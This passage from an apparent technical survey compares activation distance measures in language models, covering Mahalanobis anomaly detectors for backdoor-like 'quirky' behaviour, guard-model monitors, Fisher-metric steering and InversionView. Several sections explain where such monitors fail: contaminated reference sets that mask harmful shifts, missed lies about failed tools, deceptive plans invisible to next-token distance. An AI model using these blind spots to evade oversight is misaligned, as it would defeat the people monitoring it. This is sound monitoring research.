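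Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) created a simple version of this problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detector's reference set held only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names of each type, and the detector had to give the Bob-like prompts higher scores.

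Using many names made the test harder. In an earlier version with only "Alice" and "Bob", a detector could succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was missing. The new design also separates unfamiliar questions from changes in how the model answers, since the hard Alice questions are unfamiliar but the model answers them in the normal way.

The team compared full Mahalanobis distance with several alternatives. The local outlier factor compares how densely reference activations surround a test activation with how densely they surround its nearest neighbors. Two other scores use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary. One is the diagonal Mahalanobis distance between feature values, and the other counts the active features that never appeared in the reference set.

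The paper describes truncated Mahalanobis distance but gives no results for it. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, published those in an earlier update on Mistral. The table gives the AUROC after combining the scores from all layers.

| Task (Mistral 7B) | Full Mahalanobis | Truncated Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
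| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.999 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.988 | 0.754 | 0.846 |
| Logical entailment | 0.568 | 0.673 | 0.513 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.871 | 0.796 | 0.846 |

Truncation improved results on logical entailment but made them much worse on the hemisphere task, where much of the signal must have been outside the top components, so the dilution example alone isn't a good reason to truncate by default. The later paper reports an average of 0.816 for full Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, below the local outlier factor's 0.846, so the ranking of these two methods isn't settled.

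On Llama, the results split sharply by task.

| Task (Llama 3.1 8B) | Full Mahalanobis | Local outlier factor | Diagonal Mahalanobis on features | Count of new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.986 |
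| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| City population | 0.491 | 0.581 | 0.486 | 0.481 |
| Logical entailment* | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Hemisphere* | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.508 | 0.501 |
| Science questions* | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.393 | 0.455 |

*Llama did not learn to answer differently for Bob on these tasks.

The average for full Mahalanobis distance, 0.741, describes neither group of tasks well. It includes three tasks with no abnormal behavior to find. But the distance did little better than guessing even on sentiment and population, where Llama did learn the faulty rules.

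Changing the detector made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the count of new features. Success depended more on how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were, which Johnston and colleagues measured by dividing the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

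Detectors did better with access to a batch of unlabeled test activations. The best such detector whitens the test activations with the reference covariance, then gives extra weight to the direction in which they vary most. This counteracts dilution because a shift in some of the activations raises the variance in the direction of the shift. If half the activations are shifted by three standard deviations, the variance in that direction is 3.25 instead of 1. The detector's average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. However, it only works after many examples of the bad behavior have accumulated, which is too late if the first one could be catastrophic.

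### Tests on unsafe text

Chen, Kur and colleagues tested six models on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, full Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.893. But with a threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples, it caught only 41% to 64% of the unsafe ones, while a linear probe caught at least 90%. The probe was trained on labeled unsafe examples, so its results show what is possible when the danger is already known.

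They also tried to avoid dilution. In Llama 3 8B, 72 principal components accounted for 90% of the variance across 16,384 sparse autoencoder features, and within groups of similar inputs, the median number needed was 22. (Activations for true and false statements can also vary mostly in a few directions.) Two detectors that use this low-dimensional structure averaged 0.904 and 0.909, only slightly better than full Mahalanobis distance.

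In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They excluded seven types of failure from its training data, then tested it on those types. With thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard model with 9 billion parameters caught an average of 38.8% of failures. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of its final-layer activations from those of safe training conversations raised this to 44.8%. Tripling the size of the guard model instead raised it only to 40.4%.

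The gain depended on the choice of activation. The guard model's last-token activation gave the 44.8%, while averaging over tokens gave 39.3%. The gain also varied by type of failure. Detection of jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 64.7%, but detection of insecure code rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

### Unusual does not mean unsafe

Feng and colleagues also translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The detector worked as designed, since the reference set contained no Swahili, but anyone who took the alarms as evidence of danger would have been wrong.

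Chen, Kur and colleagues found the same weakness in one of their own detectors, which measures distance to the nearest cluster of harmless examples. When the harmless test data included two unfamiliar kinds of text, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. It was below 0.5 in three of them, so a random harmless input usually scored higher than a random unsafe one. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, raised the AUROC to at least 0.96. However, this adjustment gives up part of the original aim, which was to work without unsafe examples.

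The correction for Swahili was even easier. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the share of failures caught stayed at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues recommend this once a developer has verified that the flagged conversations are harmless.

### Typical does not mean safe

The ease of that correction is also a warning, because harmful examples in the reference set could hide harmful behavior in the same way. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a fraction f of the reference activations has a shift of s standard deviations in one direction. They raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1 + fs², so the shift adds only about

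s² / (1 + fs²)

to the squared distance. However large the shift is, this can't exceed 1/f. In the example with 8,192 directions, a shift of 50 standard deviations adds 2,500 if the reference set is clean, which is almost 20 times the usual standard deviation of 128. If 1% of the reference activations already have the same shift, it adds only 96, which is too little to notice.

A reference set drawn from a model's ordinary use is risky because it may contain the behavior the monitor is supposed to find. A low score shows only that an activation resembles the reference set.

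A low score isn't reassuring even when the reference set is clean. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, adding Mahalanobis distance caught only 2.7% of conversations in which a model lied about tools that were missing or had failed. They suggest that the guard model's activations lose distinctions that were irrelevant to its training. If so, its activations may barely differ between honest and false reports, and a better covariance estimate wouldn't help much.

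Llama's results on sentiment and population fit this pattern. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop abnormal behavior that matters in practice but that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

Mahalanobis distance sometimes flagged unusual cases better when it used the activations' estimated effects on the output instead of the activations. For each attention head, Johnston and colleagues estimated how much replacing its output with an average would change the model's preference between "Yes" and "No". For Mistral on the logical entailment task, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.908 with these estimated effects, compared with 0.568 with activations in the earlier runs. For Llama, however, the AUROC across tasks averaged only 0.639 with estimated effects, compared with 0.741 with activations.

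## Measuring distance by the change in the model's output

Replacing one activation with another and measuring how the model's prediction changes is the most direct test of whether the difference between them matters to the model. This needs no reference set, and a coordinate with huge values can't dominate the result unless it affects the output. But the usual version compares only next-token predictions, so two activations that encode different facts or plans can have a distance of almost zero if they lead to nearly the same prediction.

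### Replacing one activation with another

The distance from x to y is KL(p ‖ p′), where p is the next-token distribution with x in place and p′ is the distribution after y replaces x at the same layer and token. Each replacement needs its own run through the later layers, so comparing all pairs among 1,000 activations in both directions takes almost a million partial runs.

The distance depends on the rest of the text, which stays in place during the swap. Suppose x is the activation at the last word of "Paris is the capital of" and y is the activation at the last word of "Rome is the capital of". In an early layer, the model may not yet have copied the city's name to the last word. Replacing x with y then barely changes the prediction, because later attention blocks can still read "Paris" from the first word. In a late layer, the same swap may change "France" to "Italy". A small distance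 therefore means that the difference between x and y matters little at that layer and position, even though the two full texts may lead to different predictions.

A different measurement compares the predictions that the two texts produce on their own. It needs only one run per text, but it describes the whole network, so it can't distinguish one layer from another.

### The local approximation

For small changes, a formula can replace the second run. Let f be the vector that enters the unembedding, and let wₜ be the unembedding row for token t, so the token's logit is wₜ · f. If f changes by Δ, the logit changes by sₜ = wₜ · Δ. Putting the new logits into softmax gives an exact expression:

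KL(p ‖ p′) = ln(average of eˢ) − average of s

Both averages weight each token by its original probability. When the logit changes are small, the right-hand side is approximately half their variance:

KL(p ‖ p′) ≈ ½ × variance of s = ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, with each token again weighted by its probability. If "cup" and "glass" share nearly all the probability, raising both logits equally adds almost no variance, while raising only one adds a lot.

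The last step takes this back to an earlier layer. A small change δ to the activation there changes f by approximately Jδ, where the Jacobian matrix J contains the rate at which each coordinate of f changes with each coordinate of the activation. Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

KL(p ‖ p′) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric. It replaces the Σ⁻¹ of Mahalanobis distance, but its weights come from the model's sensitivity instead of the spread of a reference set. J and H depend on the activation and its text, so each activation has its own G.

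KL divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its slope there is zero and the formula has no term proportional to δ. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the curvature of the later layers drops out of the second derivative for the same reason. G is therefore the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at δ = 0, even though J is only a linear approximation of the later layers.

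With only two possible outputs, G is p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the logit difference. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives this form for a small network. In the toy model from the first section, p is 0.711 and g is (0.1, −0.1). The approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.0023 for candidate B, 0.0092 for A and 0.083 for C. The exact values are 0.0024, 0.0088 and 0.072, so the error grows from 2% for B, the smallest change, to 16% for C, the largest.

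### Calculating with G without building it

In a model with 4,096 coordinates, building J takes thousands of extra passes through the later layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, avoid this by computing only the product of G with a chosen vector v, in three steps:

1. To get Jv, add a tiny multiple of v to the activation and run the later layers, then subtract the same multiple and run them again. The difference between the two final vectors, divided by twice the multiple, is approximately Jv.
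2. To multiply by H, compute the logit changes that Jv causes, subtract their probability-weighted average, weight each by its token's probability, and multiply by the transposed unembedding matrix.
3. To multiply by Jᵀ, run one backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training.

The distance to a single candidate needs only the first step and the variance of the resulting logit changes. But that step takes two partial runs, whereas replacing the activation takes one and gives the exact answer. The approximation saves time only when a researcher compares one activation with many candidates. With 140 products, Wang and colleagues find the 50 directions u₁ to u₅₀ that affect the output most, along with their weights λ₁ to λ₅₀. After that,

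δᵀGδ ≈ λ₁(u₁ · δ)² + … + λ₅₀(u₅₀ · δ)²

needs only 50 dot products per candidate and no more runs of the model.

Fifty directions can be enough because few directions affect the output much. Wang and colleagues measured the effective rank of G, which would equal the number of coordinates if every direction affected the output equally. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, the median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096, it was between three and six, although this calculation included only the top 50 directions. Downstream-effect distance therefore gives little weight to most of the difference between two activations, while full Mahalanobis distance gives thousands of directions equal weight.

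On the larger models, Wang and colleagues also save time by including only the 1,000 most likely tokens in H. This suits their texts, which they selected so that the three most likely tokens held at least 70% of the probability, but it may be less accurate on other texts. In the texts that Picozzi used to study H, the 512 most likely tokens held 90% of the probability on average, and 94% of the texts needed more than 1,024 tokens to reach 99%. Picozzi also describes a version of the calculation that uses the whole vocabulary.

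### The causal inner product

H changes with every prediction, but the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses one covariance matrix for all contexts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the squared length of an activation difference δ as δᵀCδ, where C is the covariance of the unembedding rows with every token in the vocabulary weighted equally. H would equal C if the model assigned every token the same probability.

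A researcher therefore has to compute C only once, but C also counts logit changes that are irrelevant in context. After "She poured the milk into the", C gives the same weight to a change in the gap between the logits for "Tuesday" and "parliament" as to an equal change in the gap between the logits for "cup" and "glass".

Researchers mainly use the causal inner product to compare concepts, each represented by a difference between unembedding rows, such as the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". C describes the spread of the rows, not of the activations, so comparing rows requires C⁻¹. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does this by whitening the rows and then taking ordinary dot products. It treats products near zero as a sign that two concepts can vary approximately independently.

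That interpretation is doubtful. Park and colleagues reported that such independent concepts are orthogonal under the causal inner product. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that later work weakened this evidence by showing that random concepts can also be nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same orthogonality after whitening a random, untrained unembedding matrix, so training can't explain it.

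Whitening brings the cosine between unrelated vectors closer to zero because it increases the effective number of dimensions in which they vary. If that number is k, the cosine between two unrelated random vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√k. When a few directions dominate and k is 25, cosines of 0.2 are common. Whitening spreads the variation evenly over all dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation falls to 0.016 and almost any two unrelated vectors look orthogonal. A cosine near zero is therefore informative only if random concepts, whitened in the same way, usually have cosines further from zero.

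Vector lengths may separate real concepts from random ones better than angles do. A reader commenting on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeated a related test on the vocabulary of Gemma, Google's open model. The reader found that random sets of tokens formed the same shapes as animal names but lay closer to the center.

### Tests of the pullback Fisher metric

Picozzi compared the KL divergence predicted by G with the measured value in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. These covered 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For small changes, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224. This agreement is expected because the formula was derived for small changes, but it confirms that the formula works in trained networks, including some that aren't transformers.

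Steering is a harder test because it requires larger changes. The aim is to change one property of the output and disturb everything else as little as possible. Let q be the gradient of a score for that property with respect to the activation. Of the changes δ that raise the score by a fixed amount, the one with the smallest δᵀGδ points along G⁻¹q. Suppose G is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and q is (1, 1). Raising the score by 1 along q takes a change of (0.5, 0.5), which gives ½ δᵀGδ = 0.625. The change (0.2, 0.8) raises the score by the same amount but gives only 0.4, because it is mostly in the direction to which the output is less sensitive.

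Wang and colleagues built FishBack, their steering method, on this idea. They tested it on three verb changes: "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". For each text, they steered the model until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability. They measured the off-target KL, the KL divergence among all the other tokens. The table gives the median off-target KL of each alternative divided by FishBack's, so values above 1 favor FishBack. It covers layers 3 to 11 of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers tested in the two larger models.

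| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five existing steering methods | 1.42–6.52 | 2.20–3.50 | 1.77–3.61 |
| Best of the five, chosen separately for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with Euclidean distance in place of G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the most relevant to the choice of distance, because the two versions differ only in whether they use G. In GPT-2 Small and Llama, the gain over the Euclidean version was smaller than the gain over any of the five existing methods. Some of FishBack's advantage over those methods therefore probably comes from other parts of its design, such as recomputing the direction after each step, although each ratio covers a different set of cases. The gain over the Euclidean version is larger in Qwen, but that version reached only 23–36% of its targets there, so the comparison leaves out most cases.

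The gain also varies a lot. In Llama, the Euclidean version did better in about 30% of cases. At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the difference between the versions was no longer significant. All three concepts are verb endings, so the results don't show how large the gain would be for a property such as honesty.

Using H at an earlier layer without the Jacobian doesn't work well. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen, this shortcut caused 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target KL as G did, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, it gave almost the same direction as Euclidean distance (cosine 0.95). In GPT-2 Small, it was worse than Euclidean distance at three of four layers. Like H, the causal inner product describes the space just before the unembedding, so there is little reason to expect it to work in earlier layers.

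Picozzi ran a broader steering test, with 3,515 measurements on 11 models, and predicted in advance how much more Euclidean steering would disturb other tokens than steering with G. The median ratio of the measured to the predicted advantage was 0.967. As the changes grew across three sizes, the average ratio fell from 0.918 to 0.860 and then 0.755. (Picozzi also used G to predict the effect of removing individual sparse autoencoder features.)

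### Agreement between models

To test whether output distances are more similar across models than activation distances, Picozzi gave ten models the same 200 sentence openings and computed the distance between every pair of openings in each model. The output distance was the Fisher–Rao distance between the two next-token predictions p and r,

2 arccos(√(p₁r₁) + √(p₂r₂) + …)

which, unlike KL divergence, is symmetric and never exceeds π. For very similar predictions, its square is about twice the KL divergence. The rank correlation between two models' distances averaged 0.88 for outputs, compared with 0.62 for cosine distances between mid-layer activations and 0.61 for those in the last layer.

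Part of this gap is unsurprising, because training rewards all language models for predicting similar text, so their predictions should become similar even if their internal activations don't. Picozzi used cosine distance for the activations, so a few dominant coordinates could also have lowered the agreement. The result is a good reason to use output distances when comparing models. It is much weaker evidence about which distance best describes the activations at one layer, because each text's prediction reflects the whole network.

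### Small and large changes behave differently

Two real activations are usually too far apart for the local approximation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 Small toward random directions without changing their length. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees (a cosine distance of 0.23). They call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the KL divergence rose immediately.

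Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the model corrects small errors, which it would need to do if it stores more features than it has dimensions and those features interfere with one another. They also warn that there may be a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on activations that no text produces.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured where the plateau ends. They moved 1,000 activations in small steps toward other real activations, about 40 units away on average, and tracked the effect on the last layer. The effect grew fastest after about 21 units, roughly halfway, compared with about 26 units when they moved toward random points. G describes the area around the starting point, but the other activation is usually beyond the edge of the plateau.

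J at the starting point also reveals little about where that edge is. *Activation plateaus* (2025) studied pairs of texts that differ only in their last token and gradually changed one activation into the other in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's and then switched quickly to the second's, while for others it changed steadily. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks peaked sharply where the output switched, and J at either end would not show that peak. The plateaus were flatter and their edges sharper when more layers lay between the change and the measurement, so the local approximation is probably least reliable for distant activations in early layers.

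FishBack can work despite this because finding a good steering direction takes less accuracy than measuring distance well. Wang and colleagues built artificial models in which they could compute the best direction exactly. The steering steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range in which theory guarantees an accurate KL estimate, but FishBack's direction still had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the best one. There is no similar assurance that G will rank distant neighbors correctly. G is suited to small edits and to finding directions that affect the output strongly, while comparing two real activations calls for direct replacement.

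### Confident predictions make everything look close

The factor p(1 − p) in the two-token formula is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but 0.001 when p is 0.999. The same small change in the logit difference therefore causes 250 times less KL divergence when the model is 99.9% sure of the next token. If a text ends in "the United States of", nearly every candidate activation may look close, because few of them make "America" unlikely.

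In the two-token case, this doesn't change which candidate is closest to a given activation, because the same factor multiplies every squared distance. But it does make thresholds misleading, since a cutoff of 0.01 could admit only a few neighbors for one activation and hundreds for another, even if the activations are equally spread out around both. With more than two tokens, confidence also changes which directions contribute most to the distance, because H gives little weight to differences between unlikely tokens.

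The local approximation is also less accurate when the model is confident. Suppose a change lowers the probability of the first token from 99.9% to 50%. The logit difference falls by 6.9, and the exact KL divergence is 0.69. The approximation gives ½ × 0.001 × 6.9², or about 0.024, which is 29 times too small.

Measuring each distance relative to the average distance from the same activation to random other activations makes thresholds more comparable between texts, but it can't detect differences that don't measurably change the prediction. Weighting all tokens equally, as the causal inner product does, stops the model's confidence from affecting the weights, but it also counts irrelevant tokens.

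### Information that doesn't affect the next token

Downstream-effect distance can miss differences that affect only later tokens, which is its most serious weakness for anyone looking for hidden plans or knowledge. Suppose a model will begin its answer with "I" whether the answer is honest or deceptive. The two activations may differ in a way that determines the rest of the answer, but replacing one with the other leaves the next token unchanged, so the distance between them is close to zero. The same applies to a fact that is encoded in the activations but not yet relevant to the output.

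The distance is rarely exactly zero. Picozzi cites research showing that much of a prompt can be reconstructed from the next-token probabilities alone, so hidden information may slightly change the probabilities of unlikely tokens. But KL divergence gives those changes very little weight. Doubling a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.02% adds only about 0.00003 to the divergence.

There are three main ways to include more of this information.

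| Remedy | Differences it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the KL divergence over a longer continuation | Those that affect later tokens | The continuation may never touch on the hidden information |
| Compare activations in a later layer | Those that reach that layer, even if no token changes | It requires another choice of distance |
| Average G over several prompts | Those that affect the prediction in at least one prompt | It applies only to small changes |

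The first remedy is to leave the replacement in place, give the original and altered runs the same continuation, and add up the KL divergences at each token. Picozzi uses this sum to measure how much steering disturbs other text. Computing the sum takes only one extra run per continuation, because a transformer can process all the tokens of a known text at once.

The result depends on the continuation. If the researcher suspects that an activation encodes a password, the continuation should include a question about the password, but it shouldn't state the password before the answer, because the model could then read it from the text in both runs. The replacement also has to happen before the last attention block, because later tokens can read an activation only through attention. A change made after that block affects only the prediction of the next token. A small total doesn't prove that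 the activation lacks the information, because the model may be able to read it from another token.

Giglemiani and colleagues used the second remedy, measuring Euclidean distance in the last layer because plots of KL divergence tended to obscure the plateaus. This also avoids the problem with confident predictions. However, a few coordinates can dominate distances in the later layer, as in the original one, so the checks for outlier dimensions still apply. A large distance in a later layer also doesn't show that the model will ever use the difference. A middle layer may be better than the last for finding a plan, because the last layer's activation only has to determine the next token.

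Picozzi tested the third remedy by learning one steering vector from four prompts and measuring how much it disturbed the continuations of four other prompts. Averaging G over those other prompts reduced the disturbance by a factor of about three to six compared with Euclidean steering. The disturbance was also at most half as large as when G was averaged over the four prompts used to learn the vector. The directions that matter in one set of prompts are therefore a poor guide to those in another. An average over prompts that contain no question about a plan would still miss the plan, and prompts with confident predictions contribute little to the average.

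## Explaining an activation by the inputs around it

InversionView explains an activation by what inputs with similar activations have in common. The explanation depends on the choice of distance, how many of these inputs the researcher looks at, and which inputs were available to choose from.

### How InversionView finds neighbors

In InversionView, Huang and colleagues call the neighborhood of an activation z its ε-preimage. It contains every allowed input x for which

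D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the activation that x produces at the same place in the network, D is the distance and ε is the threshold. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so checking them all is rarely possible. Huang and colleagues instead train a second network, the decoder, which takes an activation and generates inputs that could have produced it. They train it on activations from the original model, each paired with the input it came from. To get varied neighbors and not just copies of the original input, they add noise to the activation and sample less likely tokens from the decoder more often.

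The decoder can make mistakes, so Huang and colleagues run every generated input through the original model and measure the distance between its activation and z. This catches false neighbors but not missing ones. If the decoder never generated a certain kind of neighbor, the inputs it did generate would have more in common than the full neighborhood does, and a researcher would overstate what the activation encodes. Huang and colleagues checked for missing neighbors in a model that adds three-digit numbers, with only 810,000 possible inputs. For the eight activations they tested, the decoder gave every true neighbor a reasonable chance of appearing.

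### Counting letters and copying names

Another of their models has two layers and 64 coordinates. It reads strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and predicts how many times the letter after the bar occurs before the bar (here 8). They used Euclidean distance divided by the length of the vector z, with a threshold of 0.1.

For a string with three g's, they compared the neighbors before and after the first layer's feed-forward block. Before the block, g was the letter to count in all the neighbors, but some contained four g's, and two of these were closer than one with three g's. After the block, all the neighbors had three g's, because the block had moved the activations for different counts further apart. At the colon in the next layer, the neighbors also included strings where the letter to count was c or m and the count was three, so the activation there encodes the count but very little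 about the letter.

Neighbors can share a property that the model doesn't use, so Huang and colleagues also replaced activations along this path with those from a string that differed in one letter. This accounted for the entire change in the model's preference between the two counts. They also tried replacements from arbitrary strings and found that the model uses string length as a rough cue, which fits the neighbors' tendency to have similar lengths.

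GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to 26 attention heads, including head 9.9, a "name mover" that copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. Huang and colleagues studied this head's output at the word "to" in a sentence about Justin, and found that Justin was the recipient in every input whose output was within a cosine distance of 0.1. Their interpretations agreed with the earlier research for 23 of the 26 heads.

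One of the three exceptions, head 5.9, seemed to encode almost nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest it may detect when a sentence contains two names, one of them repeated. Nearly all the inputs in the pool of possible neighbors had this pattern, so the pattern couldn't distinguish neighbors from other inputs. A neighborhood can only reveal properties that vary within the pool.

### Why the threshold had to change

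Huang and colleagues also tried normalized Euclidean distance on GPT-2 Small. Many neighborhoods were tiny or empty at a threshold of 0.1, but at 0.4 the neighbors led to the same interpretations as cosine distance. The researchers attribute the need for a higher threshold to dimension, since activations have 768 coordinates in GPT-2 Small and 64 or 32 in their other models. They argue that cosine distance is the better choice in high-dimensional spaces because few activations there are close in Euclidean distance.

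Most of the change is just a difference in scale. For activations of equal length, the cosine distance is half the square of the normalized Euclidean distance:

| Normalized Euclidean threshold | Equivalent cosine threshold | Largest angle allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 6° |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 23° |
| 0.447 | 0.1 | 26° |

Raising the Euclidean threshold to 0.4 therefore allowed nearly the same angles as the cosine threshold of 0.1.

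In one of their examples, a head encodes which of the two names comes first. Among the samples they display, the farthest one with the same order as the query is at a Euclidean distance of 0.331 from it, and the nearest one with the opposite order is at 0.476. If the activations have equal lengths, these correspond to cosine distances of 0.055 and 0.113. A Euclidean threshold of 0.4 or a cosine threshold of 0.1 would separate the two orders in these samples.

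Another reason dimension is a weak explanation is that the outputs of each head in GPT-2 Small vary in at most 64 directions, no more than in the letter-counting model. Each head computes a vector with 64 coordinates and then maps it linearly into the 768 coordinates of the residual stream.

Differences in length also make the Euclidean threshold stricter. A candidate 20% longer than the query reaches a normalized Euclidean distance of 0.4 at a cosine distance of only 0.05. This strictness is appropriate only if length carries information at that point in the network.

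A cosine distance threshold of 0.1 is also stricter in some models than in others. In the layers of OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B that Holmström and colleagues measured, random activations have an average cosine distance of 0.01, so at least 90% of random pairs are within 0.1 of each other. A researcher who reused the threshold from GPT-2 Small in these layers would find neighbors with nothing in common, and might wrongly conclude that the activation encodes nothing.

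### Neighborhoods that are too narrow or too wide

Looking only at the nearest few inputs can make an irrelevant detail seem important. In the addition model, Huang and colleagues examined the activation at the plus sign in "982+347". The nearest inputs all began with 98, which suggested that the activation encoded the first two digits. But no two activations at that position were more than 0.0184 apart, so a slightly wider neighborhood contained every possible input. The small distances alone don't show that the differences between activations are irrelevant, because a large vector shared by all activations would make every normalized distance small. Replacing the activation with its average barely changed the predictions, with a KL divergence below one millionth, which is stronger evidence that the differences are irrelevant.

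A wider neighborhood supports a weaker claim. For one head's output on "550+737", the closest inputs all had a first number starting with 5 and a second starting with 7. At a distance of 0.009, the neighborhood also included inputs with those two digits swapped. From 0.073 on, only the 5 was common to all the inputs. Huang and colleagues argue that such readings differ in detail but don't conflict. This is true if the distance measure stays the same, because the wider neighborhood contains the narrower one, and adding inputs can only remove shared properties. With two different measures, neither neighborhood has to contain the other, so the readings can conflict.

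Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents the fact that someone is testing it. The pool of 10,000 prompts includes 200 safety tests, 40 of which use the same template as the query. The query's 20 nearest neighbors all use that template. Their activations may be close to the query's only because the prompts share wording, so the auditor can't conclude from them that the model represents being tested.

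A second auditor looks at the 1,000 nearest neighbors and finds the 40 template prompts, 60 other tests and 900 ordinary prompts. This auditor also makes a mistake, taking the lack of a property common to all of them as proof that the model doesn't represent being tested. Without the template prompts, 60 of the remaining 960 neighbors are tests, compared with about 15 in a random selection of that size. Something makes other tests similar to the query, though it could be their subject matter. To check, the auditor can add ordinary prompts on the same subjects and see whether the tests remain closer.

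Information can be present in an activation even if a well-chosen neighborhood doesn't reveal it. A property that shifts activations slightly in one direction hardly affects which inputs are closest when other differences are large, but a probe may still detect it easily, as with the language of a token in Qwen3-8B. InversionView deliberately counts information as present only if it changes the activation substantially, so a negative result means that the property has little effect on the chosen distance.

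### A protocol for comparing distances

Comparing two distances at the same numerical threshold mixes the effect of the distance with the effect of neighborhood size. The following steps separate the two effects.

1. Fix the pool. Use the same inputs, layer and token position for both distances. Include inputs that share the query's wording but not its meaning, and the reverse.

2. Check that the activation matters. Replace it with the pool's average and measure the change in the output. If nothing changes, as at the plus sign, its neighbors say little about what the model uses.

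3. Match by size. Take the k nearest inputs under each distance, for several values of k, such as 10, 50 and 200. For each k, also record how the distance to the farthest neighbor compares with the average distance from the query to random inputs. If the two are nearly equal, the neighbors are hardly closer than chance.

4. Compute the Jaccard overlap, which is s / (2k − s) for two lists that share s inputs.

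5. Have someone write the explanations blind. Give the lists to a person or a language model without revealing which distance produced them, and mix in some lists of random inputs. If the random lists also get confident explanations, then finding a common theme is weak evidence.

6. Test the explanations on new inputs. Use each one to predict which unseen inputs will be close to the query, then measure their distances.

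In a made-up example, a researcher gives a customer-service model the query "I still haven't received the refund you promised" and finds the ten nearest messages in a pool of 2,000, first by cosine distance and then by Mahalanobis distance. Six messages are on both lists, so the overlap is 6 / (20 − 6), or 0.43. Two random lists of ten from this pool would share 0.05 messages on average, so the distances agree far more than they would by chance. But they disagree on four neighbors out of ten, which is more than twice the change that Cain measured after altering a network's coordinates without altering its predictions.

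The overlap doesn't show whether the explanation changes. Suppose the six shared messages are complaints about refunds. The four found only by cosine distance are polite questions about refunds, and the four found only by Mahalanobis distance are complaints about late deliveries. A blind reader would describe the cosine list as "messages about refunds" and the Mahalanobis list as "complaints", and each description would fit all ten messages in its list. If the other eight messages had also been complaints about refunds, the overlap would still be 0.43, but the two explanations would match.

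In the first case, the researcher has to name the distance when saying that the activation encodes the topic or the customer's mood. To see which of the two the model uses, the researcher could swap in an activation from a polite refund question, then one from a delivery complaint, and compare the downstream effects.

### Do similar examples explain a prediction?

Some explanations justify a prediction by pointing to similar training examples, such as "this is a cat because it resembles these cats." Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements for them:

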